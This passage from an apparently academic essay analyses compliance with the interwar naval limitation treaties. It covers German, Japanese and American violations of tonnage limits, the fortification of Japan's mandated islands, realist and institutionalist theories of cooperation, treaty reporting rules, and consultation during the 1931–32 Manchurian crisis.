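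Dodge's explanation, that negotiators protect their own treaty, may well account for the Admiralty's trust in German figures before the war. It can't explain why, in 1941, the Admiralty still resisted admitting that those figures were wrong. Britain had been at war with Germany for almost two years, and there was no agreement left to protect. An admission would not have lost ministers any votes, and it would have helped the navy plan for *Bismarck*'s sister ship, *Tirpitz*.

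A more mundane explanation covers both cases. The constructors had a plausible technical reading of the ship, those who doubted it worked in another department, and no one could weigh the hull. Standard displacement is hard to establish from outside because it excludes fuel and depends on what a navy counts as equipment. An expert committed to 35,000 tons can dismiss a good deal of evidence before he has to change his mind. On this view, the treaty contributed by supplying the figure everyone started from. If Germany had declared nothing, British analysts would have had to make their own estimate from scratch.

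### Japan's cruisers and American carriers

Hoffman accepts that Japan cheated on its cruisers, by as much as 3,000 tons a ship, but plays down the effect. He says the extra weight only allowed each ship more guns, armor, fuel or ammunition, and did not increase the number of ships Japan could have.

Understating the tonnage of heavy cruisers did not let Japan build more of them, because the 1922 treaty did not limit their number and the 1930 treaty limited it directly, to twelve. For light cruisers, the 1930 treaty limited only Japan's total tonnage, to 100,450 tons, so understating each ship made room for more. Japan built four ships of the *Mogami* class. If it understated each by even 2,000 tons, it hid 8,000 tons, nearly enough for another cruiser at the declared size. Understating a light cruiser's tonnage was therefore more serious after 1930, when it also broke a quantitative limit.

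Some of the excess weight may have begun as estimating errors. Naval architects often miss their target weight, and Japanese designers were trying to fit a great deal into 10,000 tons. But a navy that finds its new cruiser is far too heavy and keeps declaring the old figure is cheating from then on.

The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also 3,000 tons over. The 1922 treaty permitted up to 3,000 tons of added protection against air and submarine attack when a power rebuilt a ship it was keeping, and the navy claimed this allowance on top of the 33,000-ton limit for converted carriers. The argument is weak, because the two ships were unfinished battlecruiser hulls and the 33,000-ton limit was meant for just this kind of conversion. Hoffman counts it as bending the treaty, which seems fair. He also mentions that the United States modernized its old battleships so extensively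 that Britain protested.

The Americans were claiming a right, though, and other governments could dispute it, whereas they would have to discover a false declaration before they could object to it. The British protest over the battleships shows that openly stretching the rules can at least start an argument.

Britain and Japan took full advantage of the lack of a cap on cruiser numbers. Costlow describes how both turned to building cruisers after 1922, and quotes the historian Sadao Asada's judgment that the Japanese navy meant its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. By 1927, according to Hoffman, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction and the United States had 155,000. Apart from the false tonnages, Japan's buildup was legal and Britain was doing the same, though people sometimes count it against Japan.

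### Did Japan fortify its Pacific islands?

Japan's other alleged violation took place in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands, north of the equator, which it had taken from Germany in 1914. Japan governed them under a League of Nations mandate, whose conditions included a ban on building fortifications and military or naval bases there. The Washington treaty's freeze on Pacific bases covered other Japanese islands. The two promises had different texts and ended at different times, and accounts of the islands often confuse them.

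For example, *Japanese Defenses in the Marshalls*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Pacific war, correctly separates the two promises at first but ends by accusing Japan of having broken both. Its evidence doesn't support the charge that Japan broke the Washington treaty. The chapter describes the airfields, wireless stations and other works that Japan built from 1934 as "cultural and industrial facilities", which could serve either commerce or war. It finds unmistakable fortification only from 1940, when the treaty had been out of force for three years.

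Later evidence strongly suggests that Japan fortified the mandated islands. In 1940 the navy set aside more than 4.6 million yen, over a million dollars, for "lighthouses" in the islands. The approved items included barracks, ammunition stores and command posts, but no towers, searchlights or foghorns. Between November 1940 and May 1941 Japan assigned almost 50 million yen to airfields and seaplane bases. Spennemann recounts in *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia* that a battalion of Japanese prisoners began work in late 1939 at Wotje, one of the main bases in the Marshalls. Japan had left the League in 1935, but the army's historians hold that leaving did not release it from its promise not to fortify the islands.

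What happened before 1937 is harder to settle. King's *The Islands of the Japanese Mandate in 1937* finds no evidence that Japan had broken the ban on fortification by that year. It relies mainly on Mark Peattie, who wrote the standard history of Japanese rule in the islands. Peattie thought that someone flying over the Marianas or Carolines in 1937 would have seen much the same facilities as an American airline had on Guam. In the Marshalls they might have seen Japanese warships, which no agreement forbade. But Peattie also found that between 1934 and 1937 the navy steadily took over from the civilian government in deciding where to put facilities and how to design them.

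The archaeologist Colt Denfeld, whom King also quotes, goes further. Construction of Aslito airfield on Saipan began in 1934. Denfeld concluded from the building plans that most of the buildings in facilities of this kind were bombproof and that some had purposes with no civilian use, such as assembling torpedoes. If the plans for Aslito's military buildings date from the start of the work, Japan was breaking the mandate while the naval treaties were still in force. But King doesn't say when those buildings were planned or built, and the case for an early violation is much weaker if the navy added them later.

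The mandate made all this worse by never defining "fortifications" or "bases", so Japan could call a runway an economic improvement, and often it was one. The islands had a real sugar industry and a large fishing fleet, and by 1937 almost 90 percent of Saipan's people were Japanese. Several outside observers toured the islands with official permission and came away believing Japan's assurances. The League's Mandates Commission was less satisfied. *Mandated Islands*, a United Press Association report from early 1936, describes how the commission repeatedly asked what Japan was building and received only a general statement about harbor improvements. Japan's port rules may have begun as a way to protect Japanese trade, but by then they had kept most foreign ships away for years, which would also have hidden any airbase.

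On the present evidence, Japan broke its promise to the League by 1940 and probably began preparing to do so in the mid-1930s. No one has shown that it broke the Washington freeze.

### The secret battleships

The *Yamato* class is the most commonly cited example of Japanese cheating, and the least justified. *Yamato* and her sister *Musashi* were the largest battleships ever built. Writers usually give their size as 72,000 tons, which includes fuel. Their standard displacement was somewhat over 60,000 tons, still far beyond the 35,000 that the treaties allowed.

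Japan began design work in 1934, the year it gave notice, and laid the first keel in 1937. The treaties had just expired, and they had limited only the ships a navy built or acquired, not its design work. Hoffman notes that the United States was by then free to build ships of the same size but chose to keep to a size that fit the Panama Canal.

Japan carefully hid the ships. When the United States, Britain and France asked in early 1938 whether it was building beyond 35,000 tons, it declined to give any assurance. Unlike Germany, which was obliged to report *Bismarck*'s size and gave a false figure, Japan no longer owed anyone the information and withheld it. The three governments concluded from the refusal that Japan was exceeding 35,000 tons, and they used the 1936 treaty's procedure to raise their limit on battleship size.

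Japan can still be faulted for planning a 60,000-ton battleship in 1934 while it was discussing naval limits in London, since it cannot have had much hope that the talks would succeed. But the plans are evidence of Japan's intentions, which could be hostile without Japan breaking a treaty.

### Why did the United States build so little?

The United States did fall short of its treaty limits, as realists say, but not in every class of ship. It kept the battleships that the Washington treaty listed, and there was no limit on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. The clearest shortfall was in aircraft carriers, which were still more than 50,000 tons under the American limit in 1936. After 1930 the United States was also slow to build the new cruisers and other light warships that the London treaty allowed.

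According to Hoffman's figures, Congress authorized only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines from 1923 to 1932, and it repeatedly stretched out the work on those. Naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near there until 1934, though this comparison makes his case look a little stronger because 1918 was a year of war. President Herbert Hoover asked for no new ships. At his request, Congress cut construction money in 1931 and removed it for the next two years.

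Costlow thinks the treaties were partly responsible. He argues that Congress hesitated to pay for ships because it expected further agreements that might restrict or scrap them, and that American leaders sometimes held back for fear of provoking an arms race. In Britain, the same expectation made it awkward for the Admiralty to request more carriers while politicians were discussing large reductions. This claim is more precise than the lulling effect, because a legislator who expects the next conference to scrap a cruiser has a sensible reason not to buy it even if he feels no safer.

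But Costlow's own first lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made, and the chronology supports it. The United States and Britain both began cutting back their navies before anyone had signed a naval treaty. In 1919 Congress rejected Wilson's new building program, slowed the existing one and cut funding for sailors below what the navy needed to man its existing ships. The following year it cut the naval budget again and voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. The British cabinet decided in August 1919 to stop all warship construction in progress, and that year it told the services to assume there would be no great war for ten years.

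Congress also provided almost no money to fortify the American base in Hawaii, although the Washington treaty allowed it and no future conference was going to scrap a harbor. The expectation of further treaties therefore can't explain the lack of funding. Those who think the treaties lulled the United States can still argue that complacency spread from ships to everything else.

The navy's own preferences also played a part. The navy regularly asked for enough carriers to reach the treaty limit, and Congress refused. But Hoffman reports that the General Board, the admirals who advised on shipbuilding, ranked carriers last among its priorities and modernizing old battleships first. Congress could reasonably think that refusing a carrier would not upset the admirals for long.

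The revival of American warship building is perhaps the best evidence that the treaties were not what had held Congress back. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt started new warships with money meant for economic recovery. In March 1934 the Vinson–Trammell Act, named for the chairmen of the two congressional naval committees, authorized the navy to build up to full treaty strength, although Congress still had to vote the money each year. The treaties were still in force when the act passed. They had almost three years left to run, and Japan did not give notice until that December. But by then the country had a new president, the Depression had made shipyard jobs more valuable, and Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931–32.

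The act also used the treaty limits as a target. Supporters of a bigger navy could say they were asking only for what the United States had already agreed to have, which sounded modest. So the treaties may have helped the navy in 1934 in the same way Costlow thinks they hurt it in the 1920s. His argument probably has some force for particular years, such as those just before the 1927 and 1930 conferences, but thrift, isolationism and then the Depression explain far more.

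### Elected governments and cheating

By the 1930s every authoritarian government in this record had hidden something. Nazi Germany lied about its battleships and cruisers, Fascist Italy apparently lied about *Gorizia*, and Japan's government, which the military increasingly dominated after 1932, concealed its activities in the islands. The United States and Britain did nothing comparable. The evidence from the 1930s alone fits compliance asymmetry fairly well.

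The 1920s do not fit the pattern. Weimar Germany broke its limits under elected governments. From 1924 to 1932, Japan's cabinets were drawn from parties that competed in elections, and it began most of its overweight cruisers in those years. The same cabinets kept the battleship limits and signed the London treaty. In 1930 and 1931, under the last of the liberal cabinets, naval building fell to its lowest level since the war. Japan could also be very open. Pyke (2017) describes how the Navy Ministry answered the American naval attaché's letters in full, down to the number of aircraft and the air stations it planned. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because no treaty limited naval aircraft, so Japan had no violation to hide there.

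It is unclear how much Japanese cabinets knew about the cruisers. An admiral always ran the Navy Ministry, and civilian ministers had few ways to check a ship's weight. This suggests that compliance depends on whether elected politicians control the navy, not just on whether a country holds elections. Even this narrower version of the theory doesn't explain Germany, where the politicians knew about the violations.

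Resentment of the limits explains who broke them better than regime type does. Germans of nearly every party hated Versailles, and much of the Japanese navy hated the 60 percent ratio. The United States and Britain had the highest limits and had largely written the rules. The Americans also seldom had anything to gain by cheating, because Congress would not fund even the full tonnage they were allowed. A limit tested their compliance only when it constrained what they wanted to build, as it did with the two big carriers. They exceeded that limit by 3,000 tons and cited a treaty clause as justification.

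Democracy's real contribution may have been that American admirals cited a treaty clause to justify their ships. They had to explain the ships to a Congress and a press that included people eager to catch them out, so a dubious legal argument was safer than a lie. Weimar Germany's admirals also faced a parliament and a press, but hardly anyone in either wanted to expose them.

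## How do institutionalists say the treaties produced cooperation?

No court or police force enforced the naval treaties, yet the three largest navies kept to the limit on new capital ships until it expired. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist who did much to develop institutionalism, started from this kind of puzzle. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) called lasting patterns of cooperation an apparent anomaly for realism. In *International Institutions*, Keohane (1998) defined institutions as the rules that govern parts of world politics and the organizations that help carry them out. The naval treaties met only the first half of that definition, since they had detailed rules but no inspectors or secretariat.

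Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply to Mearsheimer's claim that institutions have no independent effect on states. They agree with realists that governments are self-interested, that no higher authority can enforce their promises, and that they cooperate only if they have significant interests in common. But governments with such interests may still fail to cooperate, because they don't trust each other or can't agree on terms. Rules can help with both problems, so they claim that, for a given balance of power and interests, it matters whether an institution exists.

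### What each navy knew

Realists say that a government unsure of its rival's intentions must assume the worst. Keohane and Martin point out that this is expensive, and that better information lets a government plan for what is likely instead. Suppose British admirals see a one-in-four chance that Japan is secretly building a battleship, and would start building one of their own in response. If reliable information reduces the chance to one in fifty, they can save the money, and Japan has no new British ship to match.

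The 1922 treaty required each navy to tell the others the keel date, standard displacement and main dimensions of any new capital ship it built as a replacement. For years there was little to report, because almost nobody was building any. The ban on new ships probably gave the navies more information than the reports did. A battleship occupies a shipyard for years, so it's hard to hide, but it's easy to lie about its weight. Keohane and Martin cite a similar finding from Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea, that compliance depended on the type of rule. Rules about the kinds of tanks a ship could have greatly reduced deliberate dumping of oil. The naval record fits this finding, since the big navies obeyed the ban on new capital ships while several navies cheated on the size of individual ships.

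The mechanism works only if the information is true. Germany's false figure for *Bismarck* left the Admiralty more confident and less accurate than it might have been with no figure.

### The cost of cheating

Theorists often use the Prisoner's Dilemma to describe the fear of cheating. Each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Neither has a reason to keep a promise if they play only once, but if the game repeats, a navy that cheats this year has to expect its rival to build in later years.

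Cheating is more attractive when detection is slow and leaders are short-sighted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each navy, a year of building while the other holds back is worth 5, and a year of open racing is worth 1. Compared with mutual restraint, a cheater gains 2 a year until the rival notices and loses 2 a year from then on. Let *d* be how much a government values next year compared with this one, and let *n* be the number of years the rival takes to notice. Restraint pays if *d* to the power *n* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. If the rival notices after one year, *d* must be at least 0.5. If the rival takes four years, *d* must be at least about 0.84. A government that expects war soon will discount the later years heavily, which makes cheating more attractive to it.

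This reasoning fails if everyone knows when the game will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so restraint in that year makes no sense, and the same argument applies to the year before. The 1922 treaty partly avoided this problem by staying in force until two years after someone gave notice. It also provided for another conference after eight years, and the 1930 treaty called for one in 1935. But once Japan gave notice in December 1934, everyone knew the last day. The simple model predicts that navies would start battleships early, in 1935 and 1936, but the three largest navies started none in those years. Britain began its next two on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Perhaps governments cared about their reputations outside the treaty, or perhaps their designs were not ready sooner.

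Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that cooperation is also more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating. The 1922 bargain over bases reduced both the potential loss and the potential gain.

### Battleships for bases

Katō accepted a limit of 60 percent of the American battleship total in return for the freeze on Pacific bases. Keohane and Martin would call this issue linkage. Linking two issues makes trades possible that neither issue would allow by itself. Japan could tolerate this limit while the Americans had no major base nearby. Linkage also gives each side something to withhold if the other cheats. If Japan had built past its ratio, the United States would have had a strong argument for fortifying Guam.

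The trade also made small violations less dangerous. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the joint limits on battleships and bases as an attempt to favor defense in the Pacific. Each fleet would be strong near home and weak across the ocean, so an extra 3,000 tons on a Japanese cruiser would not threaten California.

Mearsheimer might object that governments can make such trades without an institution. Keohane and Martin respond with the example of the 1982 Falklands War, when Britain wanted its European Community partners to impose sanctions on Argentina. Britain secured them partly through a link to the Community's budget that would not have existed outside the institution. The example is less helpful for 1922, when no standing body existed and the delegates had to create the link themselves.

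It is also unclear how far the links extended. Capistrano, in a London School of Economics thesis on British diplomacy at the conference, describes a dispute among historians. Many follow Akira Iriye in describing a "Washington system", while Ian Nish objected that British diplomats did not see the treaties as interlocking. The dispute matters because a link deters a government only if it thinks its partners will act on it. No clause made the naval limits depend on good behavior in China, so Japan did not automatically lose any of its rights under the naval treaty when it seized Manchuria.

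### Settling on a number

Mearsheimer had criticized institutionalists for considering only cheating. Keohane and Martin reply that states that want an agreement may also disagree about which one. Almost any fixed ratio would have stopped the battleship race, but each navy had its own preference. Such disagreements are easier to settle when there is a focal point, a solution that stands out enough that each side expects the others to accept it.

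Hughes measured the fleets as they stood, including partly built ships, and named the ships that each country would scrap or stop building. This gave delegates a specific list to negotiate over instead of the open-ended question of how large a navy each country needed. When Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, a huge new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, the delegates kept the ratio and adjusted the list. They let the United States finish two more ships and Britain build two. They agreed on a treaty in under three months.

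The same ratio was available at Geneva in 1927, but it didn't produce an agreement. According to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, the talks failed because British and American positions on cruisers were incompatible and because of technical problems over submarines. Both governments accepted parity in principle, but Britain wanted many light cruisers and the United States wanted heavy ones. The ratio was of little use as a focal point because they disagreed about what to count.

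Keohane and Martin also think that Mearsheimer exaggerates the problem of relative gains. They cite Duncan Snidal's finding that worries about relative gains should rarely block cooperation if the joint benefits are large or if more than two states take part. Both conditions held in 1922. A government that refused a deal because one rival would gain more from it might fall behind a third state. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, feared that if Japan and the United States built against each other, one of the fleets might eventually turn on Britain.

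### Jervis's conditions in 1922

The political scientist Robert Jervis was more cautious about applying these ideas to defense. In *Security regimes* (1982), he argued that regimes, or lasting sets of shared rules and expectations, are harder to establish in defense than in economics. Security is often competitive, mistakes can be fatal, and a state can't easily tell how much security it has or needs. He also argued that a regime must involve more than following short-run self-interest. His example was the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers of the early nineteenth century restrained themselves because they expected the others to do the same.

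Jervis gave four conditions for such a regime to form. One is that the great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself, so they must be fairly content with what they have or can get without a major war. Britain met this condition in 1922. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), a collection of essays, quotes the foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, defining the British aim in 1921 as "to keep what we have obtained". The United States wanted a higher naval rank but no new territory. Japan is the doubtful case, though it agreed to give up its rights in the Chinese province of Shantung and retreated from the more extreme demands it had made on China in 1915.

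Each power must also believe that the others value mutual security. This condition was only weakly met in 1922, although the delegates seem to have trusted one another more than their navies did. American planners were preparing for an advance across the Pacific in case of war with Japan, and Japanese naval leaders had regarded the United States as a potential enemy since 1907.

The third condition is that no major power thinks expansion is the best route to security. Japan's cabinet met this condition in 1922, but parts of its army did not. David Armstrong, in Goldstein and Maurer's collection, refers to army men who had maintained all along that only force would win Japan its place. They acted on that belief in Manchuria in 1931.

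Finally, states must see war and unrestrained competition as costly, as they did three years after the First World War, in the middle of a slump. Curzon sent Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, a telegram about what failure would mean. According to Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, Curzon feared an arms race that Britain lacked the money and political will to run.

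### Goldman's two kinds of arms control

Jervis's conditions are mostly political, and Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) also emphasizes politics. She argues that Cold War theorists drew too narrow an idea of arms control from two superpowers and their nuclear weapons. In the interwar record, one strategy combined limits on forces with the settlement of political disputes, while another dealt only with technical limits. She thinks arms control can restructure relations between powers as well as regulate a military balance. John H. Maurer, an editor of the Washington Conference essays, praised the book for setting arms control in its political context and for offering guidelines on when it is likely to fail.

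The Washington package belongs to the first strategy. The Four-Power Treaty let Britain end its alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans, without isolating Japan. The Nine-Power Treaty and a separate agreement on Shantung dealt with China. The naval ratio changed relations between Britain and the United States. Britain was already losing its supremacy at sea, but the treaty let it concede parity by agreement. In 1919 an adviser to President Wilson had warned Lloyd George that a naval race would leave their countries facing each other as Britain and Germany had before the war. After 1922 the two countries still quarreled, but mostly over cruisers.

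China was the weakest part of the settlement. Its delegates asked the powers not to sign agreements concerning China without consulting it. According to Armstrong, the powers would promise only to make no agreement that infringed the general principles they had just adopted. He thinks the conference's success in arms control ultimately depended on China's recovery, but China had no government able to take advantage of what the powers offered. If political settlement determines how much arms control can achieve, this was a serious gap.

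Goldman traces the technical and political sides of naval arms control throughout the treaty system, and her distinction is a fairly good way to classify the later conferences. Geneva was a technical negotiation about cruisers and submarines. The historian Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, writes that naval officers had more say in the talks after Washington and that this had something to do with their slow progress. Some people at the time saw the danger of treating disarmament as a technical matter. In January 1930 The Spectator drew attention to a preface by Philip Kerr, a former secretary to Lloyd George, whose main point was that disarmament is "fundamentally a political problem".

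The London treaty of 1930 is harder to explain this way. It consisted largely of tonnage limits and settled nothing new in Asia, yet the three main powers accepted it. One can reply that it relied on the political settlement of 1922, which still stood. By the second London conference, Japan controlled Manchuria and the delegates were discussing fleet totals and gun sizes. It is hard to say whether a wider agenda would have saved that conference, since there may have been no settlement in China acceptable to both Japan and the United States.

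### Did the treaties only record harmony?

Skeptics can use Goldman's argument against institutionalists. If the political settlement produced the cooperation, the tonnage limits may simply have recorded it. The powers cooperated while none of them was determined to change the order in East Asia, and stopped once Japan was. An article in War on the Rocks describes the treaty as dependent on particular domestic and international political conditions. A history published by the U.S. Navy adds that voters in Britain, France and Italy were rejecting high defense spending, so their leaders expected to benefit from a conference. Jervis's list strengthens the objection. If a regime can form only when all the powers are already content, fairly trusting and afraid of an arms race, it may contribute little to their cooperation.

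Keohane distinguishes harmony from cooperation in *After Hegemony* (1984). In harmony, each government's preferred policy already suits the others, so nobody has to change anything. In cooperation, governments adjust policies that conflict. There was no harmony in the Pacific in 1921. Japan and the United States were building battleships against each other, and Harding had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine" shortly after his election. The powers shared an interest in stopping, but that doesn't end a race if each side is waiting for the other. This explanation is stronger for Japan, which had good reason to keep building while American battleships were under construction, than for the United States, where Congress had begun to cut the navy before the conference met.

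Keohane and Martin also argue that an institution can matter without working under all conditions. Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but says that the balance of power behind it was what counted. They reply that institutions work together with power and interests, so their effect varies with both. A contract is useful even though it also needs a willing buyer and seller. Keohane had argued earlier that a regime which supplies good information gives its members a reason to keep it, even after the conditions that produced it have changed. If so, the naval treaties should have survived some loss of harmony among their members, though not a Japanese government determined to get rid of them.

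### What would tell the two apart?

Keohane and Martin admit that nobody can vary an institution while holding everything else constant. They suggest looking for cases in which conditions change quickly but the institution doesn't, or in which different institutions face similar pressures. The naval treaties come close to providing both kinds of case.

From 1922 to 1930 the same governments, with the same fears and budgets, faced a cap on battleships and none on the number of cruisers. If the treaty had only recorded what they already wanted, they should have built fewer ships of both classes. Instead, battleship building almost stopped while Britain and Japan turned to cruisers. This favors the institutionalists, but governments had chosen which ships to cap and may have picked those they were most willing to give up. Hoffman offers some evidence against that, finding from budget requests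 that all three navies would have put battleships ahead of carriers. Finance ministers may still have been glad to be rid of the most expensive ships.

The rules stayed the same after 1931 even though the politics changed. A treaty that only reflected harmony should have collapsed soon after Japan seized Manchuria, but Japan waited more than three years to give notice and kept to the battleship limit for two more. A skeptic can say that Japan lost little by waiting, because it needed the time to design its new ships. The skeptic would be wrong if documents showed that Japanese admirals wanted to lay keels sooner, had the money, and were refused because of the treaty. If the documents show that ministers talked only about money, the skeptic is probably right.

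The later conferences offer another test of whether rules and practice make bargaining easier. If they do, governments should have reached agreement faster than their political relations alone would suggest. At Geneva, Britain and the United States failed to agree even though they had a working treaty and a ratio to start from. That failure is hard for institutionalists to explain, but it is also hard for the skeptics, who would expect two countries with no territorial quarrel to agree easily.

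## Did the treaties make rival navies more open and less afraid?

If the treaties did more than reflect an existing calm, navies should have learned facts about one another that they could not easily get elsewhere, governments should have consulted when trouble arose, and each admiralty should have had less to fear from rival fleets. Any of these could have happened without the others, since a navy can announce every ship it builds and still frighten its rivals.

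### What did the navies have to report?

Each treaty required more reporting than the last. The 1922 treaty required it only for new capital ships and aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The 1930 treaty added nearly all cruisers, destroyers and submarines (NavWeaps transcription). The 1936 treaty set no fleet totals but had much longer rules on disclosure (His Majesty's Stationery Office).

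| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships covered | Capital ships and carriers | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well | All of these |
| Timing | "Promptly", with no number of days | For the added classes, within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion | Building program by the end of April each year; details of each ship at least four months before its keel, and again within a month of completion |
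| Details | Dates of approval, keel and completion; standard displacement, length, beam and draft | Type, dates, standard displacement, length, beam, draft and size of the largest gun | The 1930 details plus engine power, speed, fuel, number of guns, torpedo tubes, minelaying gear and aircraft |
| Later alterations | No duty | No duty | Yearly report of important changes |

Under the 1930 rule, a navy learned about a rival's cruiser after the yard had started it. Under the 1936 rule, a yard could not lay a keel until four months after the other governments had received both the yearly program and the ship's details, and an important change to the design restarted the wait. Another government could therefore object, or plan a ship of its own in reply, before the keel was laid. The signatories also promised to keep the information confidential until the country that supplied it chose to publish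 it. However, the details required in 1936 did not include armor, which an admiral would badly want to know about.

Much of what the reports contained was available anyway, so navies did not depend on them to learn how many ships a rival had. Commercial yearbooks listed the world's warships, legislatures debated naval budgets in public, and anyone who could see a shipyard could see a battleship being built there. Hoffman writes that the United States and Britain knew in the 1920s that Japan was building up its smaller warships. No treaty at that time required Japan to report any cruisers.

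Attachés and spies could not judge a ship's weight and draft from the dockside, so the treaty reports did supply new information. But Germany falsified these figures for *Bismarck*, as Japan did for its cruisers, and the treaties gave nobody the right to board ships and check.

The treaties did give the five navies a common measure of ship size. Before 1922 each navy stated tonnage in its own way, so comparing two fleets involved some guesswork. Under the shared definition of standard displacement, a 10,000-ton cruiser was supposed to displace the same amount whether it was Japanese or British. Once a government had signed a tonnage figure, hiding a ship's true size also meant lying rather than just keeping a military secret, which should have made concealment politically riskier. In practice the risk was low, because the other navies usually discovered the lie years later or not at all.

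The 1936 rules also required navies to report alterations to old ships every year. The 1922 treaty had no such requirement, which contributed to Britain's protest about the rebuilt American battleships. A yearly report would at least have given both governments the facts before they argued.

Realists can point out that the last arrangement was the most open but bound the states that needed it least. The United States, Britain and France had little reason to fear one another's fleets in 1936, and all three already published a good deal about their navies. Japan, whose plans everyone wanted to know, had left the negotiations. Institutionalists might answer that diplomats would not have drafted such detailed rules without fourteen years' practice with simpler ones. That may be true, but more skillful drafting doesn't show that any frightened government learned something that calmed it.

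### What did the powers promise to discuss?

The Washington agreements contained several promises to consult in different situations. In the text printed by the National Library of New Zealand, Article I of the Four-Power Treaty committed Britain, France, Japan and the United States to hold a joint conference if two of them quarreled over their Pacific islands and ordinary diplomacy failed. If anyone else threatened those islands, Article II required the four to "communicate with one another fully and frankly" about what to do, jointly or separately.

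The treaty ran for at least ten years and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Four-Power Treaty*, served as a substitute for the alliance between Britain and Japan. It was a weak substitute because the four powers promised only to talk, not to fight for one another as allies do. Papers Past's *Treaty a Moral Pledge* reports a speech in which Prince Tokugawa, one of the Japanese delegates, called it far-fetched to read into the treaty any pledge to go to war. An official New Zealand paper of 1922, held by the National Library of New Zealand, explains that the clauses concerned rights over islands. They did not apply to the Asian mainland, where conflict later broke out.

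The Nine-Power Treaty covered China. Article VII, in the text at the National Library of New Zealand, called for "full and frank communication" whenever any party thought a situation involved the treaty and was desirable to discuss. The article set no deadline, required no conference and provided no penalty. The Soviet Union, which bordered Manchuria and had interests there, was not a party.

Article XXI of the naval treaty allowed a power to call the other four to a conference to reconsider the limits if it thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. A government could in principle have used this clause to argue that Japanese expansion in China had made the ratio unsafe.

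### Who invoked the treaties over Manchuria?

Japanese troops seized the Manchurian city of Mukden on the night of 18 September 1931 and went on to occupy the whole region. The next day, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*, the Chinese statesman Wellington Koo suggested that the United States might open discussions under the Nine-Power Treaty.

Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London the year before and was now dealing with the crisis as secretary of state, kept the treaty in reserve. In a telegram that September, reproduced in the forum post *90 years ago today*, he said he wanted China and Japan to settle the matter directly if they could. If that failed, he favored turning to the League of Nations, and only then to the machinery of Article VII. On 22 September he told Japan that its action raised the question of the treaty. But according to the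 chronology at ibiblio, he opposed a League inquiry the next day because the Japanese ambassador had convinced him that outside pressure would weaken the civilians in the Japanese cabinet.

His caution was reasonable. The civilians might still regain control of the army, and a public accusation by eight foreign governments might well hurt them. But his caution also left the consultation clause unused during the weeks when Japan had least to give up. In October, in a message transcribed by the HyperWar Foundation, the American government told the League that it was "not oblivious" to the Nine-Power obligations and might raise them if the time came.

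By January 1932 Japan had driven the last forces of Manchuria's Chinese ruler out of the region. On 7 January Stimson notified Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any arrangement that impaired its treaty rights, including those concerning China's territory, or that was brought about by violating the Pact of Paris. This 1928 pact, also called the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renounced war as an instrument of policy. Britain declined to send a similar note. In a statement quoted by ibiblio, its Foreign Office said a formal note was unnecessary because Japan had promised to keep Manchuria open to trade. The statement upheld the commercial provisions of the Nine-Power Treaty but did not mention those about China's territory.

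Fighting then spread to Shanghai, where Britain and the United States had far more at stake. On 12 February Stimson sent the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, a draft of a joint statement "pursuant to Article seventh" of the Nine-Power Treaty. The draft, in the U.S. State Department's telegram *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, lists two Japanese acts that Stimson thought threatened the treaty's existence. Japan had refused to let any third country attend talks about Manchuria, even as an observer. And a spokesman for its Foreign Ministry had proposed demilitarized zones around China's main commercial cities. He conceded that the idea was contrary to the treaty but argued that ten years' trial had proved the treaty ineffective.

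According to the chronology at ibiblio, Britain refused four times between 11 and 15 February to join in invoking the treaty. The telephone records suggest something closer to evasion. On 16 February the American chargé in London, Ray Atherton, reported that Simon wanted to leave out any specific mention of Manchuria and concentrate on Shanghai. Atherton had the impression that Britain would sign only if all the other parties to the treaty did, or at least certain ones. Stimson objected that requiring all of them would give any one of them a veto, and that dropping Manchuria would look like giving it up. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* he tells Atherton, "I think she has let us down." Two days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932), he had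 rewritten the draft to meet all of Simon's suggestions and was insisting that the United States ought not to act alone.

No joint statement followed. On 23 February Stimson made his argument in a public letter to William Borah, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The same day, Japan rejected appeals to stop fighting.

### What the Manchurian crisis says about consultation

The governments communicated readily. Stimson and Simon spoke by telephone, and the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for that January records that Italy asked to take part in any joint action under the Nine-Power Treaty. But these governments had ambassadors and telephones, and would have talked without the treaty's Article VII. The article gave them a legal reason to act together, but they still could not agree to do so.

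Having two places to consult may even have made matters worse, because each could serve as an excuse for doing less in the other. A February telegram from Geneva in the U.S. State Department's files reported that some members of the League's Council thought British and American action had relieved the Council of part of its burden. Meanwhile, the British government was giving the League's appeal as a reason not to join the American one.

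The realist explanation is that Japan had an army in Manchuria and nobody else was willing to send one. According to the chronology, Britain and France feared that military sanctions would come at their expense, and they did not want economic sanctions without American support. American officials thought economic sanctions would be useless unless the two navies acted together. A clause requiring frank discussion does not change those calculations.

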